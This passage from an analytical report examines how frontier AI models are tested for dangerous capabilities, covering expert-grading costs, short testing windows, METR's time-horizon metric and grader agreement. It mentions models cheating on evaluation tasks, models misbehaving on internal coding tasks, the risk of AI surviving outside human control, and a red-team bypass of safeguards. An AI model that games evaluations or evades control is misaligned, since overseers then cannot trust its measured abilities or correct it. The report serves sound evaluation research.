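Even specialists may not know enough to grade. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, gave biologists questions matched to their own areas. The *Beam Model Technical Report* cites SecureBio's finding that these experts' median score was below 31%. Strict marking may explain part of this, and an expert can sometimes recognise a good answer that she couldn't have produced. But an expert who gets most of the questions in her own field wrong may not be a reliable judge of a model that answers them correctly.

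Far fewer experts can judge work on weapons. Few people have worked on biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and most of those who have did so for a government. US law treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it exists, so a retired weapons designer can't simply take freelance work marking the answers of a company's model. The marking would also reveal information, because anyone who saw a tick next to a proposed step would learn that an expert thinks it works. A detailed rubric for making a weapon would come close to being instructions.

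Limits on who may see dangerous information also apply to automatic tests, but they are easier to meet. A few people with the right clearance can write an answer key once and lock it away, and the scoring program then outputs only a number. Human graders have to read whatever each new model writes, which may include dangerous details that aren't in the key. Each additional grader is another person who has seen those details, so using three graders per answer may improve measurement but weaken security.

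Test designers often avoid the problem by leaving out the most dangerous material. The Virology Capabilities Test excludes explicitly hazardous content, and Liu and colleagues list minimizing hazardous information as one of their design principles. Ordinary virologists can then write the questions and companies can run the test without special precautions, but the test covers only skills closely related to the dangerous ones.

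AI research has no comparable secrecy laws, but the people best able to judge it are also those AI developers most want to employ. Jaffe and Sherburn's experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, NVIDIA and Microsoft Research. An outside evaluator has to outbid these employers or rely on whatever time their staff can spare. Developers can ask their own researchers, as Anthropic did in its surveys, but those researchers have a stake in the answer. Experts may also decline interesting work. Starace and colleagues wanted an original author of each paper to help with its rubric, and had to approach 42 authors before 20 agreed.

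Longer tasks make recruitment even harder. At METR's minimum rate, paying one person to attempt a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would accept, since they might have to leave their jobs to find the time. A higher fee would persuade some of them, but the people most likely to accept are those without demanding jobs, who may not be typical of the experts the assessor wants to measure.

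### Habit as a further explanation

Evaluators may also prefer automatic scoring because of their training. Software engineers routinely write test suites for their programs, and the contractors who provide METR's baselines come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. People with this background may think of a test as something a program runs, and be less likely to notice what such a test leaves out. This is conjecture, and an example from biology counts somewhat against it. Liu and colleagues, most of whom work at SecureBio, also prefer automatic scoring to human grading, partly because manual scoring takes time. If biosecurity specialists make the same choice, the time and money that human grading takes may be enough to explain it.

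Developers could also be reusing graders from training. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds, which works best when a program can check the result. Newsroom America reports that this method has driven progress in programming and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm. A developer with thousands of such tasks could set some aside for testing, which would also bring *F* close to zero. This is also conjecture. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* cites the nearest thing to evidence, METR's suggestion that models may do unusually well on a set of programming tasks called MirrorCode because the tasks have precise, checkable specifications or because companies already train on similar ones. Training on similar tasks would inflate scores, but it doesn't show that anyone chose a dangerous-capability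 test because the grader already existed.

### Who could pay, and who could hire

None of these sums is large for a leading developer. Anthropic, which recently listed its shares in what Newsroom America calls a "blockbuster IPO", could afford $180,000 per model, or three times as much if it had to triple the wage. The price of expert judging therefore does little to explain why developers of this size rely on easily graded tasks. Price matters more to independent evaluators and some government institutes, which have much smaller budgets. A million dollars for one set of baselines is a serious expense for a nonprofit, which may help explain why METR estimated most of its long task times.

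Money solves only part of the problem of hiring expert judges. A developer can pay virologists enough to put aside other work, but it can't grant a security clearance or produce more people who understand a particular weapon. A government can clear its own specialists, and its institute may be able to borrow them from a weapons laboratory, but the institute has to compete with developers' salaries for people who understand AI research. An independent evaluator can't grant clearances and has less money to offer, though experts who wouldn't work for a developer might agree to work for it.

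A developer that found enough qualified people and paid them well would still have to wait for the grading. Thirty specialists who could each spare one day a week would need five weeks to complete the 1,200 hours required for a single model.

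## How short testing periods favour automatic scoring

Outside assessors have seldom had five weeks with a model before its release. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reports that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. Windows Central adds that the short deadlines applied to OpenAI's own safety staff as well as to outside groups. When the AI newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks.

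TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test the company's newest AI models* (2025) quotes METR as saying that it evaluated OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini quickly, with only simple scaffolds, and that more elicitation would probably have raised the scores.

### How long assessors have had

Developers and evaluators sometimes state how long a test lasted. For *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen used an AI model to collect these statements from system cards and evaluators' reports, then spot-checked them. Most of the table below comes from that collection. CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing centre.

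| Model and release | Assessor | Time before release | Kind of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Outside experts | Recruitment began about seven months before; length of access not stated | Open-ended probing |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | Not stated |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Earlier version |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | Not stated |
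| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks of testing | First version four weeks before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK institute | 7 days at most | Early version |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | Successive versions, some with visible reasoning |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK institute | 8 days | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | 1 week | Included two to three days of red-teaming |
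| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK institute | 3 working days | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | 1 week | Not stated |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Two pre-release versions |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, September 2026 | UK institute | Reportedly none | None |

METR's testing periods grew longer between September 2024 and August 2025, while the UK institute's shrank from eight days for Opus 4.5 to three working days for Opus 4.6. The list may not be representative, since many developers don't disclose how long outside tests last.

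Even these figures can overstate the time available for work. Anthropic gave Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, a first version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later. It released the model on 5 February. Apollo offered no formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long to develop. Testers told Axios that they sometimes had days where they used to have weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). They often share a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reach its usage limit.

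In September 2026 the UK institute lost access to some models altogether. Anthropic did not let it test Mythos 5.1 before release, although the institute had tested Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*, cites reports that the White House then asked both companies not to share their next models with the institute until US authorities had tested them. The US government had reportedly dropped that request by 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

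### A timetable for expert judging

Automatically scored tests also need staff time. For its main suite of software tasks, METR connects to the new model and tunes the scaffold on a small set of tasks. It then launches about 1,000 runs. These should take a day, but they often need restarting because the software or a task breaks. Several people review the runs that look like cheating. The process takes at least one to two weeks, so three working days would be too short even for this suite.

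In the cost example's imaginary test, grading the 200 attempts alone would take 1,200 hours, or four weeks for ten experts working 30 hours a week. The other times in this table are rough estimates, guided by METR's experience where it applies.

| Step | Program scores the work | Ten experts score it |
|---|---|---|
| Connect to the final model and tune the scaffold | Up to a week | Up to a week |
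| Run all attempts | One to three days | One to three days |
| Recruit and brief graders | None | About three weeks, possible in advance |
| Grade | Less than a day, plus a few days to review suspected cheating | Four weeks |
| Settle disagreements | Little | Two or three days |
| Write up and let the developer check for secrets | Up to a week | Up to a week |
| Total | Two to three weeks | About seven weeks with graders ready |

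The estimate for disagreements assumes that a fifth of the attempts need an hour's discussion among three graders, or 120 hours in all. If the assessor starts recruiting only when the model arrives, the total rises to eight or nine weeks, allowing for some overlap between recruiting and the runs.

Expert judging can fit into a short testing period if the test is small enough. The reduced test in the cost example needs 80 hours of grading, which would take ten experts less than two days. But the experts would have to be briefed and free on the right days, and release dates change. The UK institute had three working days with Opus 4.6. In that time, ten experts could have graded only about 30 of the full test's 200 attempts, even if the answers had been ready on the first morning.

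Red-teaming is easier to fit into a short testing period because a single success can show that a model's safeguards can be bypassed. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK institute needed only six hours of expert work to find a way around GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyberattacks. Showing that a model can't do something takes many failed attempts, and somebody has to judge that each one really failed. Expert judging is therefore hardest to fit into a short period when it has to support a claim that a model lacks a capability.

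### Late changes to the model

Developers often keep changing a model while outsiders test it. METR received an early version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November. On 11 November it learned that it should treat the second version as final. A day later it learned that a bug might have affected the results and that it should ideally rerun its tests. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November. Unless the report says otherwise, its results are from tests run after METR learned of the bug.

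METR could do this because a program scored nearly everything. METR also scored two long programming projects by hand, with five attempts at each, but three of the five used an early version of the model. Both GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and its predecessor GPT-5 failed every attempt, so mixing versions probably made little difference here.

Suppose ten experts had started grading on Monday 10 November. By the time of the bug notice, they would have spent about 120 hours, worth $18,000, on answers that no longer counted. If the notice had come at the end of their third week, the total would have been 900 hours, worth $135,000. The briefing and any rubric would still be useful, but the experts would have to restart the grading, whereas a program can score a new set of answers overnight.

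A developer may also change a model in response to what testers find. After the UK institute got around GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final configuration before release. That test covered safeguards rather than the model's underlying ability, but the same difficulty applies to capability tests. Testers can check a late fix with a test that takes a day, but usually not with one that takes weeks.

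### The interval between releases

Even an assessor with no pre-release deadline has to finish before the next model makes the result out of date. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on 12 November 2025 and GPT-5.2 29 days later, according to DrMBL's *GPT-5.6 Release Preview*. An assessor who received GPT-5.1 two weeks before its release and needed seven weeks would have finished six days after GPT-5.2 came out. Anthropic left 73 days between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, enough for the seven-week test but not for an uplift study that takes months. The laboratory trial with 153 participants gives no direct evidence about any model released since mid-2025.

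Reviews of a developer's reasoning can also lag behind its newest models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines a report that Anthropic wrote in February. The review covers Opus 4.6 and weaker models, and METR notes that its conclusions do not apply to the stronger Claude Mythos Preview.

A finding that a model is dangerous stays valid longer than a finding that it is safe. If experts conclude that a model can help someone make a weapon, its more capable successor probably can too, unless the developer has removed the ability. But a successor may be able to help even if experts concluded that the earlier model couldn't. Release decisions often rest on findings of safety.

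### Linking a new model to an old one

Assessors could run the slow test on an earlier model and use quick tests to estimate how much the new one has improved. If *s* is the result on the slow test and *q* the result on the quick one, the estimate for the new model is

*s*(new) ≈ *s*(old) + *b* × (*q*(new) − *q*(old))

where *b* is the number of points by which the slow result usually rises for each point on the quick test. An assessor can estimate *b* from earlier models that took both tests. For an inability argument, the highest plausible value of *s*(new) must stay below the level that would count as dangerous.

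Suppose an old model scores 50% on a quick test and 30% on a slow one, in which experts judge whether its work is acceptable. A model that scored 60% on the slow test would be dangerous. In the past, each extra point on the quick test has gone with one to two extra points on the slow one. If a new model scores 55% on the quick test, experts should accept at most about 40% of its work, which is well below the danger level. If it scores 80%, the estimate for the slow test is between 60% and 90%, and the assessor can no longer call the model safe without running that test.

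METR used similar reasoning for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, though it started from a wider assessment of GPT-5 rather than an expert-graded test. In August 2025 it had concluded that later models would be very unlikely to pose catastrophic risks through automated AI research or by surviving independently of human control, if they improved on GPT-5 by no more than GPT-5 had improved on o3. It then had to check whether the new model was within that limit. GPT-5 could complete about half of the tasks that take people 2 hours 17 minutes, and the new model could complete about half of those that take about 2 hours 42 minutes.

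Both figures are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the new model ran from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. But much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which was the same for both models, so the comparison between them is more reliable than either figure alone. The hand-scored projects and other benchmarks also suggested a small improvement. METR also relied on OpenAI's assurances, which it did not verify, that the company had not suppressed relevant abilities and knew of no contrary evidence.

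METR also projected the trend forward, with a worst case for OpenAI's models of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It considered anything below 20 hours too little for the catastrophes it was studying. In February 2026, METR's first estimate for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 was about 14 and a half hours. This suggests that a margin that looks large in November may be mostly gone by spring, although it doesn't refute the projection, which covered another company's models. METR had also enlarged its task suite since the projection, and it later corrected a statistical mistake.

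Small improvements can also add up to a large one. If each model is only slightly better than the last, an assessor who compares each one only with its predecessor might never see a reason to repeat the slow test. Assessors should compare each new model with the last one that went through the slow test.

A quick test can fail to give a usable number. For GPT-5.6 Sol, released in June 2026, METR (2026) estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Excluding the attempts with cheating gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR treated none of these as a robust measurement. It still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI progress. The trend is weak support for that judgment, because a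 test before release should catch models that depart from the trend.

Saturated tests can hide how much a new model has improved. If an old model scores 97% and a new one 99%, the measured difference is small however much better the new model is. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the cybersecurity test ExploitBench, far ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. A perfect score can reveal a jump in ability but not its size. Astra scored only 42.4% on another test, ExploitGym, so that test could still measure further progress. OpenAI classed the model at its "critical" level for cybersecurity, so nobody was using these results to argue that it was harmless.

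A small improvement in a new model is reassuring only if the old one was well below the danger level. In June 2026 Anthropic placed Mythos 5 below its threshold for novel weapons, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. Even a modest gain in its successor could therefore matter, and quick tests would have to measure that gain very precisely to rule out the danger.

### Testing after release and during internal use

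Once a model is public, outside assessors can take as long as they like to test it. Their findings may still help change the safeguards or inform the next release, but the public already has the model. They may also be testing the safeguards instead of the model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that several organisations could not fully evaluate the public version of Claude Fable 5 because it refused some questions or passed them to the weaker Opus 4.8. To test the model itself, assessors would need continued access to a version without safeguards.

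A staged release gives assessors more time at less risk. According to the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), OpenAI began with a preview of GPT-5.6 for a small group of trusted partners, at the US government's request, and planned general availability within weeks. Expert graders could work during such a preview, and their findings could still affect the wider release.

Testing could also start earlier. In its report on GPT-4.5, METR (2025) warned that tests before release don't address the risks from a company's own use of a model. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, likewise argues that a model with bad intentions would already cause harm during training or internal testing. In September 2026 OpenAI said it would let outside groups assess models during training, but it named no partner and set no terms of access (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models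 during training*). Early testing gives experts more time, but they would be judging an unfinished model and would need the same kind of link to the final one.

Periodic assessments are not tied to a release date. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* proposes examining how developers use AI internally, including how much it speeds up their research. It also lists two wider risk assessments, one from February to March 2026 and the other from August to October. Internal use also provides realistic work to judge, but there may be too much for people to read. OpenAI used more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in a simulation that compared how often GPT-6 Astra and an earlier model misbehaved. Reading them all would take more than 27,000 hours at half an hour per task.

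### Delays that developers could remove

Developers choose most of these windows. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that evaluators depend on companies' goodwill and must keep it, and he attributes short windows and limited access to this dependence. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) points out that longer windows require developers' staff to oversee the work for longer and may interfere with release schedules. But they also let evaluators design tests for the particular model, fix faults and run the tests again.

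A month would be enough for much expert-judged work. With 40 experts instead of ten, the 1,200 hours of grading would take one week, and the whole timetable about three and a half weeks. The remaining obstacle would be the supply of experts rather than time, because recruiting that many specialists in advance is hard in some fields and impossible in others.

More staff can't shorten an uplift study, because participants need time to learn a procedure and carry it out, and in a biology laboratory they may have to wait for cells to grow. A developer that allowed a month for testing before every release would have time for expert grading, but its evidence about what people can do in the laboratory would still have to come from a study of an earlier model.

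## Why assessors want results that can be repeated and compared

A test is repeatable if running it again on the same model gives the same result. Its scores are comparable if a given score represents the same level of performance for every model, laboratory and year. An assessor who estimates a new model's ability from an older model's results has to assume that the two models' scores are comparable. A test can have both properties without being valid, that is, without measuring the ability the assessor is worried about.

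Milk testing shows how repeatable, comparable results can measure the wrong thing. Food laboratories commonly estimate the protein in milk by measuring its nitrogen, since most of the nitrogen in ordinary milk is in its protein. The method gives much the same figure every time, and laboratories in different countries can compare their figures. In 2008 it emerged that suppliers in China had watered down milk and added melamine, an industrial chemical rich in nitrogen, to pass the test. The readings were as consistent as before, but they no longer measured protein. A program that graded laboratory plans by counting correct technical terms would have the same fault. An expert reader might judge whether the plan would work, which is the right question, but judge it more strictly next year than this year.

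Safety policies create much of the demand for comparable numbers. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), an earlier version of METR's paper on long software tasks, notes that many developers have committed to choosing safeguards according to measured capabilities. Suppose a developer decides that any model scoring above 60% needs stronger safeguards. A strict new panel of graders might give 55% to a model that last year's panel would have given 65%, and the developer would release it without the stronger safeguards. Regulators also need comparable results, because if they treat two companies differently, they must be able to show that the models differ and not just the graders.

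Readers of developers' reports also compare scores, and they can go wrong even when a program does the scoring. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes an example from the Virology Capabilities Test. OpenAI's report on its o3 model gave o3 and the older o1 the same score, 59%, on a version where the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which designed the test, later used a harder version where the model must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. A reader who saw only OpenAI's figures would have missed the improvement.

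### The time horizon

Forecasters need scores that stay comparable for years. The measure they use most is probably METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR gives a model many tasks whose human times it has measured or estimated, and fits a curve to the results:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* the time the task takes a person, *h* the time horizon, and *β* how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is two hours and *β* is 1, the model completes 67% of one-hour tasks and 33% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is 30 minutes.

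Kwa and colleagues applied this method to 13 models released between 2019 and 2025, using 170 tasks that take people between one second and about 30 hours, and found that the time horizon had doubled roughly every seven months. In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues put the current doubling time at about 3.6 months. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has called METR's benchmark the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, used it to predict a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

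A trend like this can be accurate despite large errors, as long as the errors stay the same. If METR's scoring made every model's time horizon ten times too long, the doubling time would still be right. But suppose the true time horizon doubles every seven months while expert graders become stricter, so that the same model's measured time horizon halves every 14 months. The measured doubling time would be 14 months, and progress would seem half as fast as it was. If the graders' standards rose twice as quickly, the graph would be flat. METR's automatic scoring avoids this error because it applies the same check to every model.

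An assessor deciding whether one model is dangerous can't ignore a constant error the way a forecaster can. METR acknowledges that automatic scoring makes its tasks differ from real work. It says an eight-hour time horizon wouldn't mean that AI can automate all jobs, partly because most jobs involve "success metrics that cannot be algorithmically scored".

Kwa and colleagues looked for signs that this undermines the trend. They rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the model works. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy ones. This is somewhat reassuring about the trend, but a program scored the messy tasks too, so the comparison can't show how fast models are improving at work that only a person can judge. Time horizons also vary widely between fields. In a January note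 on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reports that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software and research tasks.

### How expert grading drifts

Experts who grade at the same time can disagree, and a panel's standards can also change from year to year. Members leave, and their replacements may care about different faults. Those who stay see better work each year, so a plan that impressed them in 2024 may look ordinary in 2026. They may also come to recognise a model by its phrasing or layout, and let their opinion of it affect the mark. Rising standards are the most worrying of these problems for dangerous-capability assessments, because they would make new models look less capable than they are.

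Blind grading, in which graders don't know who produced the work, is the usual remedy for favouritism. It works best if human work is mixed in with the models', which is expensive when experts have to produce it specially. Jaffe and Sherburn's expert attempts cost more than $9,000 each. Graders may also guess from the style who produced an answer. An editor could rewrite every answer in a neutral style, but this takes time, and a careful editor might quietly fix a model's mistakes.

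To detect a change in standards, assessors can mix old answers in with the new ones and see whether they get the same marks as before. In the cost example with three graders per answer, adding 40 old answers to the 200 new ones takes another 240 hours and costs $36,000. Even then, the check isn't very sensitive. Suppose the old panel accepted 20 of the 40 answers and the new panel accepts 14, rejecting eight that the old panel accepted and accepting two that it rejected. If standards hadn't changed, a split at least this uneven would still happen about 11% of the time. The assessor therefore couldn't be sure that standards had risen, though a drop of 15 percentage points in the acceptance rate would matter a great deal near a threshold. Graders may also recognise old answers because they read like the work of old models.

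Fixed reference answers give graders a common standard. Specialists write or choose examples of poor, adequate and excellent work, and graders place each new answer among them. Preparing the examples takes specialists' time at the start and again whenever the field changes. A model that takes a good but unfamiliar approach may get too low a mark, and once models do better than the best example, the scale can't record further progress. The assessor must also keep the examples secret, or developers might train on them, even by accident.

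The most thorough remedy is for each new panel to regrade all the old models' work, but this would be very expensive for a test the size of METR's. METR's public data cover 26 models and 228 tasks, and METR typically runs each model eight times per task. If every model attempted every task, there would be about 47,000 attempts to grade. At half an hour per attempt and $150 an hour, grading them would cost roughly $3.6 million, and that cost would recur with each new panel.

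### How repeatable automatic scores are

Automatic scores are quite repeatable in a narrow sense. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) examines repeated attempts by the same model at the same task in METR's data. In 83% of cases, the model either passed every time or failed every time. The figure would be about 60% if attempts were independent and a model's chance of success depended only on how long the task takes humans. So if METR reran the same model in the same way, most of its pass-or-fail results would probably be the same.

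However, assessors run models in different ways, which can change the results. A change of scaffold more than doubled Opus 4.6's best speedup on Anthropic's programming task. Similarly, a model that succeeds one time in ten scores 10% if the assessor averages its attempts, but has a 96% chance of passing if one success in 30 attempts is enough. Estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol also differed widely depending on how METR treated cheating.

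Published results often leave out such details. EvalEval's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, a collection of reported benchmark results, finds that 78% of the results omit at least one part of the setup. The most common omissions are the limit on the length of answers and the settings that control how a model chooses its words. Outsiders who want to repeat such a test have to guess the missing details.

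Even people who agreed on which attempts succeeded could still disagree about the time horizon, because it depends on how long the tasks take humans, and those times are noisy. Nguyen and Fithian note that for 29% of the tasks METR had no valid human timings and used an expert's estimate instead. In a March note on its statistical choices, METR (2026) estimates that 80% of timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates made without timing fall within a factor of four. The time horizon therefore depends partly on expert judgement, even though no expert grades the models' work.

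That note tested several other ways of analysing the same results. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis from November, focused on the human times. Both found large effects on the 50% time horizon.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the time horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Fix a mistake METR had made in fitting the curve | Down by up to 20% for recent models | METR |
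| Fit other reasonable curves | Down by up to 35% for recent models | METR |
| Leave out the public tasks | Down 40% for Opus 4.6; usually within 5–10% for other models | METR |
| Correct for random error in human times | Perhaps down 30% for the strongest models, but anything from 0 to 60% is possible | METR |
| Take account of people's failed attempts | Up 28–47% | ErnestScribbler |
| Assume all human times are wrong by as much as people typically differ | Up or down by a factor of 2.3 | ErnestScribbler |

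Better performance on easy tasks can also lower a model's time horizon. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's time horizon as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, it fell from 12 hours to nine. A few failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted curve slope more gently, which lengthened the time horizon, and removing them made the curve steeper. METR thinks that most reasonable choices give results within its published confidence intervals and that the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of curve. But the intervals are very wide. Cotra gives 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, which includes the 20 hours that METR had earlier treated as a limit for ruling out the catastrophes it was studying.

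Equal steps on the scale may not mean equal progress either. Nguyen and Fithian estimated from the data how difficulty rises with the time a task takes people, instead of assuming a straight line on a logarithmic scale. They found that tasks taking people from two to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI models. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though METR's graph shows both as a tenfold gain. Their method predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's did, and its estimates for some models fell outside METR's confidence intervals. They warn that difficulty could also level off or rise steeply among longer tasks, which matters because many dangerous projects would take a person weeks or months.

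To extrapolate to such projects, analysts have tried to work out how models fail. Some concluded from METR's curves that a model becomes less likely to fail the further it gets into a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the curves can't support this. Suppose a model passes 90% of easy one-hour tasks and 10% of hard ones, and half the tasks are easy, so it passes 50% overall. If the second hour is as risky as the first, the model passes 81% of easy two-hour tasks and 1% of hard ones, an average of 41%. An analyst who saw only the averages would expect 25% if the risk were constant, and might conclude that the second hour was safer.

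Repeated attempts can help distinguish the two explanations. If the risk is constant, passing a one-hour task twice in two attempts is as likely as passing a two-hour task once, so the model in this example should pass both attempts 41% of the time. If it passes both more often than that, the risk may rise during a task. Zhao found this pattern for the five strongest models in METR's first data release, under assumptions that the data can't confirm. The pattern could also mean that human time is only a rough measure of difficulty. In the larger 2026 release, the answer depended on how METR had obtained the human times.

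The rate of past progress is far more robust than any single model's score. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, it may have underestimated how long those tasks take, which could affect the doubling time. This possible bias remains untested. Forecasts are less secure, because *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* finds that four reasonable statistical models fit the same data equally well but give very different forecasts.

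All these reanalyses were possible because METR published the result of every attempt. An assessor could publish experts' verdicts in the same form, so this advantage comes more from good records than from automatic scoring. But outsiders couldn't easily check whether experts applied the same standard in 2024 and 2026.

Automatic tests can drift too. As developers train models on more automatically gradable tasks, a given score may come to mean less ability at real work. Tests that resemble models' training make progress look too fast, and scoring every answer the same way doesn't correct for this. Graders whose standards rise have the opposite effect, making progress look too slow. According to METR's January note, an assessor who wanted to keep automatic scores from losing meaning would have to write more realistic tasks than the developers train on, which is hard.

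### Reporting standards and official guidance

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, has 28 criteria, each scored as a full point, half a point or nothing. Some apply to every test, such as naming the model version and stating which scores would show that a dangerous ability is present or absent. Others depend on who grades the test.

| | Experts grade | An AI model grades |
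|---|---|---|
| Who or what graded | Qualifications and affiliations; for full credit, how many graders and how the developer recruited them | The base model; for full credit, any changes to it |
| How | Instructions, and whether grading was blind; for full credit, graders per answer and how they settled disagreements | Rubric and instructions; for full credit, a sample prompt and whether the model graded each answer more than once |
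| Agreement | Whether graders agreed closely; for full credit, a statistic | Whether the developer checked the grades against experts or another AI grader; for full credit, a statistic |

Most of this takes only a few sentences to write, but the agreement statistic can be expensive to produce. A developer that had paid one expert to grade each answer would need a second, which would add 80 hours and $12,000 per model in the reduced version of the cost example. A developer with an AI grader can get full credit without any check if it briefly explains why it didn't do one. Multiple-choice tests are exempt from both columns. STREAM therefore makes multiple-choice tests the easiest to report fully, and expert-graded tests somewhat harder than AI-graded ones. A developer that already uses several graders, however, has little extra to do.

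STREAM also makes it easier to publish expert-graded work on dangerous subjects. A developer may withhold sensitive details, such as a rubric for weapons work, without losing points if an independent body confirms that it has seen them. But the current version covers only benchmarks, not red-teaming or uplift studies, although an appendix gives some preliminary guidance on uplift studies.

Developers have had trouble meeting these criteria even for ordinary benchmarks. Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, which predate the standard. They chose the reports partly because they were unusually detailed, yet none included an example question or fully described how the developer had elicited the model's best performance. For its best-documented test, Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro fully or partly met only five of the 19 applicable criteria.

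Official US guidance has also begun with automatic tests. In January 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, published a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which gives advice on choosing, running and reporting automated benchmarks. The draft says such tests can't meet every objective but may be particularly useful when time, expertise or resources are short. NIST expects to produce voluntary guidelines for other kinds of evaluation later. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* is also about benchmarks. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, leaves out red-teaming and tests of AI agents. It says many of its practices apply to agents too, and refers readers to more detailed guidance on testing agents, including a protocol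 by METR.

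## How far experts agree when they grade the same work

Experts' standards can change over the years, and two experts can disagree about the same answer on the same day. If a mark depends heavily on who reads the answer, hiring more experts and giving them more time may not make the result very useful.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of answers to which two graders give the same mark. Suppose two experts each pass or fail the same 100 answers. They both pass 80 and both fail 5, so they agree on 85%. Of the other 15, the first expert alone passes 8 and the second alone passes 7.

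Much of this agreement could be luck, because both experts pass nearly everything. The first passes 88 answers and the second 87. If they had handed out passes at random at those rates, they would still have agreed on about 78%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how far two graders get from chance agreement towards perfect agreement:

*κ* = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.8500 − 0.7812) / (1 − 0.7812) ≈ 0.31

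A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. In this case, alpha is about 0.32. Alpha also works with more than two graders, missing marks, and scales on which a near miss should count as a small disagreement.

Both statistics depend on the mix of answers as well as on the graders. If the experts had both passed 45 answers, both failed 40 and split on the same 15, they would still have agreed on 85%, but kappa would have been 0.70. A low kappa can therefore mean that nearly all the answers were good, or nearly all bad, so the experts had little chance to show they can tell good answers from bad ones.

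How much a kappa of 0.31 matters depends on what the assessor wants to know. The two experts' totals, 88 and 87, are almost the same, so either expert's grades would do if the assessor only needs the model's average score. Agreement on individual answers matters more for an inability argument. If the passes and fails in the example were swapped, the experts would both fail 80 answers and both pass 5. At least one expert would see a success in 20 answers, but they would agree on only 5 of them. If a single success would be alarming, the assessor would have to find out who is right about the other 15.

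### What happens in practice

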